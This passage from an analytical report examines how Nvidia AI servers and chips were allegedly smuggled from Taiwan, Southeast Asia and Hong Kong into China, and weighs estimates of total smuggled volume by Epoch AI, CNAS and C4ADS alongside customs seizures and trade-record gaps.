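The transport mode is unknown for the other 66 servers. No road links Taiwan or Indonesia to China, so the direct shipment and the Indonesian ones must have gone by air or sea. They may have flown, even though the investigation started in a port. A cargo manager at China Airlines says that chips, servers and whole server racks now fly in bulk to new data centres around Asia, according to 世界新聞網's *AI設備運輸不簡單 航空貨運最怕這件事*. If the Indonesian shipments went by air, the defendants used two transport modes within a few months. The 8 servers that landed in Hong Kong could have crossed into the mainland by truck.

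#### Why May's count was 50 and August's was 56

林's Liberty Times article *50台輝達晶片AI伺服器 擬造假闖關「送中」* reports that investigators found 50 servers in warehouses in Keelung and Neihu, a district of Taipei, during the May searches. According to the indictment, 56 servers never left Taiwan. The two figures must overlap, because Flying Tiger ordered only 130 servers and 74 reached China. The other six may have been elsewhere during the searches, but the reports don't explain the difference.

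林 (2026), in *狂撈5.6億！搭載輝達高階晶片AI伺服器偷賣中國 3人收押禁見*, reported that the suspects had already smuggled out more than 50 servers. His article the next day describes the 50 seized servers as not yet exported, and the indictment supports that version.

### Whether the smugglers changed routes because of a check

The smugglers changed routes for both customers. Customer A's first 16 servers went directly to China, the next 24 went through Indonesia, and the last 56 were supposed to go through Japan. Customer B's earlier servers went through Indonesia and its later ones through Japan. The dates alone could make it look as if enforcement had pushed the smugglers from one route to the next.

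The reports do not support that conclusion. They mention no refusal, seizure or inspection between 20 January and 2 February, when customer A's shipments moved to Indonesia, and all 16 servers on the direct route had reached China. The defendants had already used Indonesia for customer B three days before they used it for customer A, so they may have reused a contact who had proved reliable.

The Japanese route was also planned early. Prosecutors say that in February 2025, eleven months before the first shipment left Taiwan, Flying Tiger's bosses planned to control a company in Japan and pass the servers through it to break the trail between Taiwan and China. The published evidence suggests that the three routes were spare channels that the group had prepared or could find quickly, which would make it easier to move shipments to another route if customs started checking one of them.

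The New York case could have encouraged the move from Indonesia to Japan, though nothing in the reported charges connects the two. American prosecutors announced the case on 19 March 2026 and described how Super Micro servers had reached China through Southeast Asia, which might well have led a smuggler to avoid the region. The last known Indonesian shipment left in February, and the first known Japanese one reached Hong Kong after 11 April. But the defendants had their Japanese plan a year earlier. The date on which the 8 servers left Taiwan would help test the explanation, which fails if they left before 19 March.

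Japan also seems to have been an unusual choice. NOWnews' *3台人走私輝達晶片至中國！首見日本洗產地 彭博：至少1批已闖關*, citing Bloomberg, says this may be the first time prosecutors are known to have investigated AI chip smuggling through Japan, while other cases involved Southeast Asia. Grunewald and Aird did not include Japan among their ten likely staging posts in 2023. Customs officers might look less closely at servers going to a close American ally, which would be a good reason to send them there.

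#### The forged permit application

Customs officers looked closely at the last 56 servers, noticed something wrong with the shipment, and told Yu that he needed an export permit from Taiwan's trade agency for strategic high-tech goods. The reports do not give the date, but this must have happened between the servers' arrival in March and the searches on 20 May.

Yu allegedly responded by pasting together pages from Super Micro's website to produce false product information, which he attached to a permit application. The agency had not issued a permit when investigators intervened. The defendants are not reported to have tried sending these servers through Indonesia or directly to China, although both routes had worked a few weeks earlier.

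This is the only point in the case where the check, the goods and the response are all known. Yu kept the same route and tried deception. The Super Micro defendants in New York and Yuan in the Houston case allegedly reacted similarly. Deception was the obvious thing for Yu to try first. Customs officers already knew about the 56 servers, so withdrawing the declaration and booking a shipment to Jakarta could have raised more suspicion, while a false application took almost no effort.

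However, the arrests stopped Yu before he could try again. If the agency had only refused the permit, he might have tried Indonesia the following week. The displacement ratio for the seized servers is zero because nobody could reroute them. A better measure would be whether customer A bought 56 servers from another smuggler, but no public information shows whether that happened.

### What an interception share of 43% means

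Customs stopped 56 of 130 servers, or 43%. This is weak evidence of the risk that smugglers in general face, even though the interception rate looks very high.

As with the American prosecutions, the figures leave out smugglers who were never caught, and including them would lower the rate by an unknown amount. The group also sent the servers in large batches, so one discovery had a big effect on the rate. If each export date represents one consignment, the group attempted six and lost one, or 17%. It lost none of the 66 servers sent directly or through Indonesia, but 56 of the 64 meant for Japan. This is weak evidence that Japan is the riskiest route, because a single customs decision accounts for the whole difference.

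The seizure could still wipe out the group's entire profit. Flying Tiger's bosses made $21,205,531 on the 74 servers after paying for them, according to *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, a report in 联合早报, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. That is about $287,000 a server. Early reports put the value or purchase price of each at between NT$10 million and NT$14 million, or roughly $310,000 to $440,000. If the group permanently loses the 56 servers and cannot pass the loss on to its customers, it loses between $17.5 million and $24.5 million.

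At those prices, a smuggler breaks even if customs seizes 40% to 48% of his servers, not counting shipping, bribes or the risk of prison.

### Why prosecutors charged forgery and breach of trust

The defendants allegedly broke American export rules, but doing so is not a crime in Taiwan, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case*. Under Taiwan's own Foreign Trade Act, exporting strategic high-tech goods to a restricted area carries up to five years in prison, while an illegal export anywhere else carries only a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million. The maximum fine is less than a third of the price of one B300 server. China counts as a restricted area for just 12 products, such as wafer-polishing machines, and AI chips are not among them, as a lawmaker complained in 聯合新聞網's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴 經長：已著手修法會盡快處理*.

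Prosecutors therefore charged the defendants with forgery and breach of trust. The forgery charges were based on the false end-user statement and export papers. In the breach-of-trust case, prosecutors treated Nvidia and Super Micro as victims whose sales rules the defendants had undermined. The alleged damage includes harm to the companies' reputations, lower share prices and penalties for late deliveries to other customers.

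In this case the gap in the export law may have made little difference to the punishment. Prosecutors are seeking five years in prison for four of the defendants, the same as the maximum for exporting strategic goods to a restricted area. But these charges depend on false documents and disloyal insiders. A dealer who lawfully owned a server and sent it to China without a permit, but without lying about it, would probably face only the fine.

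#### Customs checks and proposed laws since the case

Customs now requires inspection of the companies' exports, which prosecutors include in their list of damage. The requirement should apply whether a server leaves from Keelung harbour or Taoyuan airport, and whether the declared destination is Japan or Indonesia. A smuggler could still buy servers from another manufacturer or hide the brand. In May prosecutors said that the suspects had declared some servers under the wrong model number, according to 聯合新聞網's *海巡查緝走私槓上開花！3嫌非法出口高階AI伺服器 法官今晚裁定羈押*. If customs relies on exporters' declarations to choose what to inspect, it will miss servers declared as something else.

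Changes to the law have come more slowly. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin said in October 2026 that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list and criminalize unlicensed shipments to China, but he gave no start date, according to 聯合新聞網's *經長：先進晶片走私大陸 將有刑責*. The ministry links the plan to Taiwan's commitments under its trade agreement with the United States, which include aligning its rules with the American foreign direct product rule, as 聯合新聞網's *出口管制擬升級？* reports.

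Lawmakers have proposed a separate bill that would punish unlicensed exports of specified chips to China with up to ten years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million. It would apply the same penalties to people who send the chips through a third country or territory, according to 聯合新聞網's *我擬限制晶片、半導體關鍵材料及零組件出口至中國大陸？*. If the specified chips included those inside servers, the bill would cover all three Keelung routes.

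A legislative committee held a hearing on the bill on 2 November. Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor, argued that the ministry could restrict chip exports to China by issuing a notice under the existing law, according to 呂 in *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體*. He pointed out that Taiwan's control list does not include 3A090, the American classification for advanced AI chips. Customs officers nevertheless demanded a permit for the 56 servers, presumably under another entry, such as one for high-performance computers. Until the ministry lists AI chips explicitly, permit checks may depend on how well officers can match unfamiliar servers to a category written for older machines.

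## Hand-carried chips, road crossings and Chinese customs

Chips smuggled out of Taiwan, Singapore or the United States still have to enter mainland China. Several alleged smuggling routes ran through Hong Kong, where the last leg can be a short drive to Shenzhen or a walk across the border with a suitcase. Travellers carry too few chips to replace air or sea freight. Vans and trucks could carry far more, but nobody has shown that AI chip smugglers have switched to them. Chinese customs did little to stop these chips until late 2025, and its later campaign had different aims from the American one.

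### Six chips in a suitcase

The best-known courier is a 26-year-old Chinese student who flew home from Singapore in autumn 2023 with six Nvidia AI chips in his luggage. The Wall Street Journal reported his case in 2024. He received $600 for carrying chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Semafor. Each chip was about the size of a handheld games console, and he aroused no suspicion at the airport.

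The student's six chips were worth about $210,000, at about $35,000 each. If his ticket cost $400, the trip cost the organiser about $167 a chip, or 0.5% of the price. That is roughly twice the estimated cost of flying the chips as cargo inside a complete server, but the difference is too small to matter to a smuggler. The main limit on couriers is volume, since it would take 67 such trips to match a consignment of 50 servers with eight chips each.

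The table applies the same six-chip load to larger quantities and assumes that every server or board held eight chips. One row uses the 308 Super Micro and Dell servers that Sharetronic, a Chinese data-centre supplier, sold to a subsidiary in Shenzhen in May and June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Bloomberg. The last row uses the number of chips that Grunewald and Aird assumed a leading Chinese laboratory would need each year.

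| Quantity | Chips | Courier trips |
|---|---|---|
| One consignment of 50 servers | 400 | 67 |
| 60 boards that Alan Hsu bought in 2024 | 480 | 80 |
| 74 servers that reached China in the Keelung case | 592 | 99 |
| 308 servers sold by Sharetronic | 2,464 | 411 |
| Assumed yearly needs of one laboratory | 25,000 | 4,167 |

Even the last figure is only about eleven trips a day, which airlines could easily handle. Recruiting and supervising the couriers would be much harder. If customs catches 1% of them, there is a 49% chance that at least one of 67 trips fails. The organiser would lose only six chips on each failed trip, compared with all 400 if a freight consignment were seized. But every courier who is caught might identify the person who hired him.

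Suppose closer cargo inspections stop ten of these 50-server consignments a month, and smugglers respond with 100 extra courier trips. The couriers replace 600 of the 4,000 lost chips, a displacement ratio of 0.15. Hand carriage needs no shell company or freight forwarder, which makes it more attractive to a dealer with a few chips than to one supplying a large data centre. Semafor reported that the quantities in the underground market were too small for a technology giant but could be enough for a startup or a small research institution.

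Complete servers and racks are too heavy to carry as luggage. A DGX H100 weighs about 130 kg, and airlines generally refuse any bag over 32 kg. A smuggler could take the chips out, but the modules inside a DGX need a matching baseboard, the large circuit board that connects them. Other accelerators are sold as plug-in cards that fit many ordinary servers. Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions* does not specify which kind the student carried.

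For loose chips and boards, using a parcel or freight company is far more practical than carrying them by hand. The Justice Department did not say in its announcement how Hsu's chips travelled in the Houston case, but The Wire China, drawing on court documents, described the route of one shipment. Hsu bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024. A logistics company took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong as ordinary air cargo.

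### Combining air, sea and land

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* surveys 11 smuggling tactics, from bribing customs officers to using small submarines. Harithas, who wrote the 2024 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, rates human couriers as the tactic customs is most likely to detect. He estimates that one small FedEx freight box could hold 609 loose H100s. The student would need 102 trips to carry that many.

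Harithas says smugglers also often combine air, sea and land transport to confuse investigators. In his most elaborate example, chips go overland to a coastal village and then by fishing boat to a spot where divers pretend to find them. The chips later travel hidden inside laptops in a shipping container and finish the journey overland.

That example is hypothetical, as are several others in the study. The ratings for each tactic are Harithas's own judgements and are not based on detection rates. The study is a useful list of what smugglers could do, but it does not measure how often they do it or whether they switch between air, sea and land after a crackdown.

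Harithas also argues that each extra country and tactic greatly improves the smuggler's odds. Extra countries plausibly make the goods harder to trace, because investigators need records from another government at every step. But customs can also seize the goods at each border. If customs catches 5% of shipments at each of seven borders, about 30% never arrive. Harithas concedes that one badly forged document can ruin the operation. The smugglers in the American and Taiwanese cases allegedly used only one or two transit countries per shipment, which suggests that they saw little benefit in a longer journey.

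### Seizures at the Hong Kong and Macau crossings

Hong Kong and Macau run customs services separate from the mainland's. News reports about seizures at their crossings often mention smuggled "chips", but most of these are central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors found in every computer, rather than AI accelerators.

Pedestrians carry CPUs across the border between Macau and the mainland city of Zhuhai. Harithas recounts that in March 2023 officers at the Gongbei crossing noticed a man walking strangely and found 239 CPUs wrapped around his abdomen and legs. Macau officers later stopped five people with 212 CPUs at the Qingmao crossing, according to *Qingmao customs seizes CPUs, Gongbei customs impound toys* (Liang, 2024). Two of them had hidden the processors in their shoes.

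Drivers take larger loads from Hong Kong to Shenzhen. Hong Kong Customs (2024) found 596 CPUs in false compartments in a car at Shenzhen Bay. In November 2025 it found 1,386 CPUs and 1,700 solid-state drives in two cars at Heung Yuen Wai. Xinhua's *Hong Kong customs busts suspected smuggled electronic chips* (2026) reports the largest count, about 225,000 chips in one private car.

These chips were too cheap to be AI accelerators. The 225,000 chips were worth about $3.50 each. Based on the total in South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong customs seizes 596 high-end CPUs in cross-border smuggling case* (2024), the 596 CPUs were worth about $2,600 each, less than a tenth of the price of an H100.

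Graphics cards are harder to classify, because some AI accelerators look similar and customs officers rarely publish the model. In one case, officers stopped a van carrying live lobsters and 70 "high-value" graphics cards. HotHardware's *Smuggler Tries Hiding NVIDIA GPUs With Live Lobsters* puts the value of the whole load at around $600,000. Even if the lobsters were worth nothing, the cards averaged less than $8,600 each, so they could not all have been H100s, but they could have been cheaper AI cards.

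The AI company Anthropic cited the lobster van and a fake pregnant belly as examples of AI chip smuggling, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Smuggling*. Club386's *Chinese customs stops smuggling attempt of 44 GPUs* reports that the belly held 202 Intel processors, so at least that example did not involve AI chips.

Until late 2025, AI chip smugglers had little reason to hide their goods at the Chinese border, because customs officers generally let chips in if the importer paid the duty. Smugglers had to deceive the American seller or the authorities in the exporting country, but they could declare the chips truthfully to Chinese customs. People who hide ordinary CPUs in their shoes are presumably avoiding tax, so their arrests are weak evidence of how AI chips enter China.

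Road transport could still carry a lot of displaced freight on the final stretch. A van that carries one tonne could take seven DGX H100s, so eight trips would move 50 complete servers. But the servers would first have to reach Hong Kong by air or sea, or reach a country that borders China, such as Vietnam.

Smugglers also send electronics from Hong Kong to the mainland by ship. *香港海關破遠洋船走私案檢市值1.4億貨* (2026), by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, lists an April 2025 seizure of goods worth HK$70 million in a smuggling case involving chips bound for the mainland by ocean-going vessel. That is almost six times the value of the CPUs in the 2024 car seizure. Harithas describes a June 2023 case in which Hong Kong officers found new integrated circuits under wood pulp in 15 containers. He values them at $153.4 million, but Hong Kong Customs writes Hong Kong dollars with a plain dollar sign, so the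 value may be closer to US$20 million. Neither account identifies any of the chips as AI accelerators.

### China's own checks on Nvidia chips

Buying a US-restricted chip is not in itself a crime in China, and Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports such chips at a state-owned company. Chinese customs can still stop undeclared or falsely described goods. Since 2025 Beijing has also had reason to stop Nvidia chips because it wants Chinese companies to buy from Chinese manufacturers.

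In September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) explains that the Financial Times first reported that the order covered all Nvidia AI chips, then removed the word "all". The Financial Times's October article still describes the order as covering all Nvidia products.

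The Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* reports that teams of customs officers had begun strict checks on semiconductor shipments at major ports. They first looked for the RTX Pro 6000D and the H20, both made to comply with American rules. One source said the checks later covered all advanced semiconductors, partly to catch smuggled ones. Some officials also looked for false declarations on past imports. The new controls led to an investigation of the American trading firm Tower Research for alleged smuggling.

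Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Steps Up Customs Crackdown on Nvidia AI Chips*. The article does not name the ports or say how many shipments officers stopped.

Checks on entry to China could be harder to avoid than checks in Singapore or Taiwan, because every smuggled chip has to enter the country somewhere. In the cost model, these entry checks could raise the risk of smuggling by air, sea and road at once. But if officers concentrate on major ports, smugglers can still try a smaller crossing.

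The campaign became more important in January 2026, when Washington cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Chinese customs told the agents who handle import paperwork that the H200 could not enter the country, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. One source called this "basically a ban for now". By then Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, according to LexisNexis.

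Beijing later relaxed the ban slightly. Several large internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months, but about 600,000 more are waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people. The Hong Kong government and Nvidia did not comment.

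### Whether the Chinese checks moved traffic

Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had been shipped through intermediaries and indirect routes. They did not say how many chips, and the report does not identify the routes or modes of transport. It also has no figures from before the ban, so it cannot show how much of this traffic was new.

The stockpile is more informative, because if 600,000 chips are still in Hong Kong, smugglers have not found another route for most of the blocked chips. Even if they had already moved 30,000 H200s from the same supply, the displacement ratio would be only about 0.05.

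However, that result may not apply to ordinary smuggling. The approved H200 buyers include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which would risk a great deal by defying Chinese regulators and can still hope for permission. A smuggler with B300 servers has no American approval to wait for. Taiwanese prosecutors say 74 of these servers reached China in 2026, after the port checks began, including 16 that went there directly.

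Some of the blocked demand may also have moved to a different product. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker model that complies with American rules. These orders would not appear as displacement between smuggling channels, even if the cards replaced some of the missing H200s.

Black-market prices suggest that supply has tightened. An eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 in mainland China at the end of October 2026, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If smugglers had easily replaced the blocked chips, the price should have risen less. But demand was growing too, and Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* attributes the increase to American enforcement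 as well as the Chinese customs freeze.

If the port checks have pushed smugglers towards the roads, Hong Kong officers should eventually find AI accelerators in cars and vans. The November 2025 and July 2026 car seizures described above, both made after the checks began, involved CPUs, storage drives and very cheap chips. Two seizures are too few to rule out a shift, particularly since officers might not seize servers that drivers have correctly manifested. The charge in the July case was attempting to export unmanifested cargo.

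## What trade records, estimates and prices show about routes and volumes

Prosecutions and seizures reveal only the smugglers who got caught. To tell whether a crackdown reduced smuggling or just shifted it to other routes, researchers also need to know how many chips reach China in total. Three groups have estimated that number, others have looked for individual shipments in customs records, and the prices that Chinese dealers charge offer an indirect check. None of the published figures separates air from sea or land. The prices suggest that smugglers could not cheaply replace the supply they lost in 2026.

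### Epoch AI's estimate

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Epoch combined the results of two methods and estimated that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be roughly a third of China's total computing power for AI.

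The first method starts with a database of allegations from indictments and news reports. It leaves out attempts that are known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 |
| Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | 50,000 | About 111,000 |
| Aperia | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Li Ming | About 5,600 | About 5,600 |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 |
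| Seven smaller cases | About 8,200 | About 7,900 |
| Epoch's total | About 157,000 | About 282,000 |

The rows do not quite add up to Epoch's totals, probably because of rounding. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts convert a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by that of an H100 at the same 8-bit precision. Epoch's figures imply that a newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an older A100 as about a third of one. The six chips that the student took on a flight home from Singapore add only 1.9 H100-equivalents, because Epoch's conversion treats them as A100s.

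Super Micro and Megaspeed make up about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 89%, and both figures are uncertain. The Super Micro entry includes all $2.5 billion of servers that the Southeast Asian customer ordered, although the only diverted value prosecutors give is $510 million. The Megaspeed entry is the difference between the number of chips it imported and the number Nvidia counted at its sites. Epoch therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for Super Micro and zero to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. It then cuts the total by about a fifth to account for false or exaggerated reports.

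#### How the detection rate drives the result

Epoch next divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks journalists and investigators have detected, so the result depends on that share. A simplified version of the calculation starts from the middle of Epoch's range, which is about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Super Micro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. The other cases add 30,000, and cutting the total by a fifth leaves about 153,000.

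| Assumed share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch's full simulation of this method gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone can therefore account for nearly all of the interval's width. Epoch's main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for the rate, while a note gives 10% to 60%, both with a median of about 25%.

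That median draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch reasons that chip smuggling resembles fraud more than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. The comparison is sensible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

Dividing by a low detection rate also magnifies any error in the largest cases. At a 25% rate, the simplified total is 434,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China and 790,000 if all of them did, a difference of 356,000, more than the total in Epoch's database.

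Assuming a single detection rate is also questionable, because a scheme that moves billions of dollars' worth of servers is probably harder to hide than one that moves a few dozen. If investigators detect 60% of smuggling by large networks but only 10% by small ones, the total would be 455,000, and small networks would account for more than half of it, compared with 16% under a uniform rate. Small networks have less reason to pay for a new channel, so there would be less displacement than the Super Micro case suggests.

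Detection rates that differ by transport mode would be even more misleading. Suppose smugglers send 100 servers a month by air and 100 by sea, and investigators detect 40% of those sent by air and 10% of those sent by sea. They would find 50 servers, 40 of them in air cargo, and might conclude that most smuggled servers travel by air. If a crackdown then shifted 50 servers a month from air to sea, investigators would find only 35, a 30% drop, even though the total number smuggled had not changed.

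Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth about $12.1 million at Kuala Lumpur International Airport on 15 October 2026, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. They linked the servers to a syndicate behind five attempted operations, one of which had led to the seizure of 72 servers in June. The October seizure is good evidence that some smugglers use airports, but it does not show how many servers move through seaports, where airport officers do not search.

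#### The estimate from Chinese dealers

Epoch's second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 dealers for that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips.

The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips per dealer, giving a total of roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, and including the rest raises the total to 144,000. For 2025, it widens the range to 20–200 dealers and allows for very large dealers between April and July, when the United States had banned sales of the H20 to China. The Financial Times reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost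 $400 million worth of chips in that period.

This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch then averages random draws from the two methods, giving more weight to the first. The combined interval is narrower than either original interval because a very high draw from one method is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other.

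The real uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million, because that narrowing depends on the two methods making unrelated errors. Several cases appear in both, and Epoch acknowledges that dealers in the Financial Times investigation may have sold servers from the alleged Super Micro scheme. Epoch also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, which is slightly more confident than its interval, which leaves a 5% chance of a total below 290,000.

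### Other estimates and Nvidia's denials

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips (CNAS, 2025). Sellers who stated their stock had about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024.

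ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, projected the CNAS figure to 2025. The table gives the medians that Epoch compares. The single-year medians do not add up to the median for the whole period.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 136,000 | 216,000 | 378,000 |
| Chips: Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents: CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
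| H100-equivalents: Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates are close given how uncertain they are, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took much of its dealer model from the same CNAS paper. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the error affects all three estimates. Epoch's case database is the main source of independent evidence, and two disputed cases dominate it.

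Epoch's total is higher mainly because Epoch assumes smugglers carried newer chips. It estimates that the number of chips rose by about 66% from 2024 to 2025, while their computing power tripled.

Nvidia has disputed that smuggling happens on any such scale. It said there was "no evidence of chip diversion", a claim that Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* contrasts with China's healthy black market. According to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, the company also told the news site The Information that it had not seen evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched". Alan Hsu's guilty plea in the Houston case shows that some diversion took place, but it is little guide to the total, so Nvidia's scepticism could still be reasonable if the company were disputing only the higher estimates.

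In November 2026, a Chinese company's loan documents listed a GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kg, at a data centre in Shanghai, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that the company's largest systems were too big to smuggle. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese manufacturer, traced the rack's serial number to a Malaysian customer that had received the rack as a sample in late 2025, The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports. Neither article explains how the rack got from the customer to Shanghai.

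### What trade records capture

Customs records can show who sent a shipment, who received it and what route it took, even if nobody has been arrested. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each.

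Neither C4ADS's summary nor the fuller account in Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* gives the transport mode. Some high-value records lacked a weight or a freight charge, which together would often be enough to distinguish air from sea, since air freight costs far more per kilogram.

Two Hong Kong companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International Limited, dominated the imports. Profit New traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. If the $13.4 million includes that day's trade, 65% of it came from that day, so C4ADS's "consistent pattern" depends heavily on one buyer.

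Tom's Hardware suggests that Profit New was hurrying to beat the tighter export controls of April 2025. That explanation is doubtful because those controls mainly affected the H20, while C4ADS was tracking chips the United States had already restricted, such as the A100 and H100.

An earlier search produced even less. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) found six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060. On one route, the chips went from Taiwan to Etron Vietnam and then to a similarly named company in Suzhou.

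C4ADS also searched Chinese government contracts. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Sellers often hid them in large orders for other equipment. The contracts show that the chips were for sale inside China, but not how they got there.

These searches find only shipments whose documents name the chip, so they miss a smuggler who writes "computer parts" on the customs form. The records therefore overrepresent routes where traders describe their goods accurately, which may be why Vietnam is more prominent here than in the American prosecutions. At $35,000 per H100-equivalent, Epoch's median would be worth about $23 billion, so the 50 shipments represent less than 0.1% of that value.

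#### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese figures

Comparing national totals can catch some of what a search for chip names misses. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China. Epoch says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. Such a gap would appear if smugglers lied only to the exporting country.

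Such gaps can also have innocent causes. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a trader in Singapore who resells them to China, Chinese customs may record Malaysia as the origin while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. The gap is still some of the best evidence of large shipments on a particular route. To measure displacement, researchers would need to find out whether the gap narrowed after Malaysia tightened its checks and whether similar gaps appeared for Thailand or Indonesia.

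Computer exports from Taiwan to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The increase followed several smuggling arrests, so it could reflect smuggling displaced from other countries. But buyers also wanted chips before a planned American rule took effect, and Malaysia was building many data centres, so the cause of the increase is hard to determine.

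### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed shows how one company can change the national estimate. It was formed in 2023, when the Chinese gaming company 7Road split off its Singapore business, and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch. Nvidia's staff counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites.

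The remaining 50,000 chips, or 37%, may have gone to China or been waiting in warehouses, or Megaspeed may have sold them legally to another data centre. If Nvidia counted before the last deliveries, part of the gap would reflect timing. But a count at a data centre can also be too high, since prosecutors allege that replicas fooled Super Micro's auditors.

The Information alleges that a network involving Megaspeed diverted about 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion, though Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India. If the allegation is true, other companies must have supplied many of the chips, because the total exceeds Megaspeed's known imports. Replacing the Megaspeed entry in Epoch's database with the alleged figure would raise the database total from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 400,000.

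Internal documents seen by Reuters list $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. They include a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 more, both involving Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary (not the freight forwarder Apex Logistics). The price of about $3.45 million per system suggests that these are complete racks.

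Both deals amended an agreement to supply computing power from data centres abroad. The documents do not show any hardware reaching China, and Megaspeed could have supplied Chinese customers with a great deal of computing power without sending them any servers. Adding the $13.3 billion to an estimate of smuggled chips would therefore be a mistake.

The American government responded slowly. It opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send them controlled goods, and BIS will refuse by default. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows American export rules.

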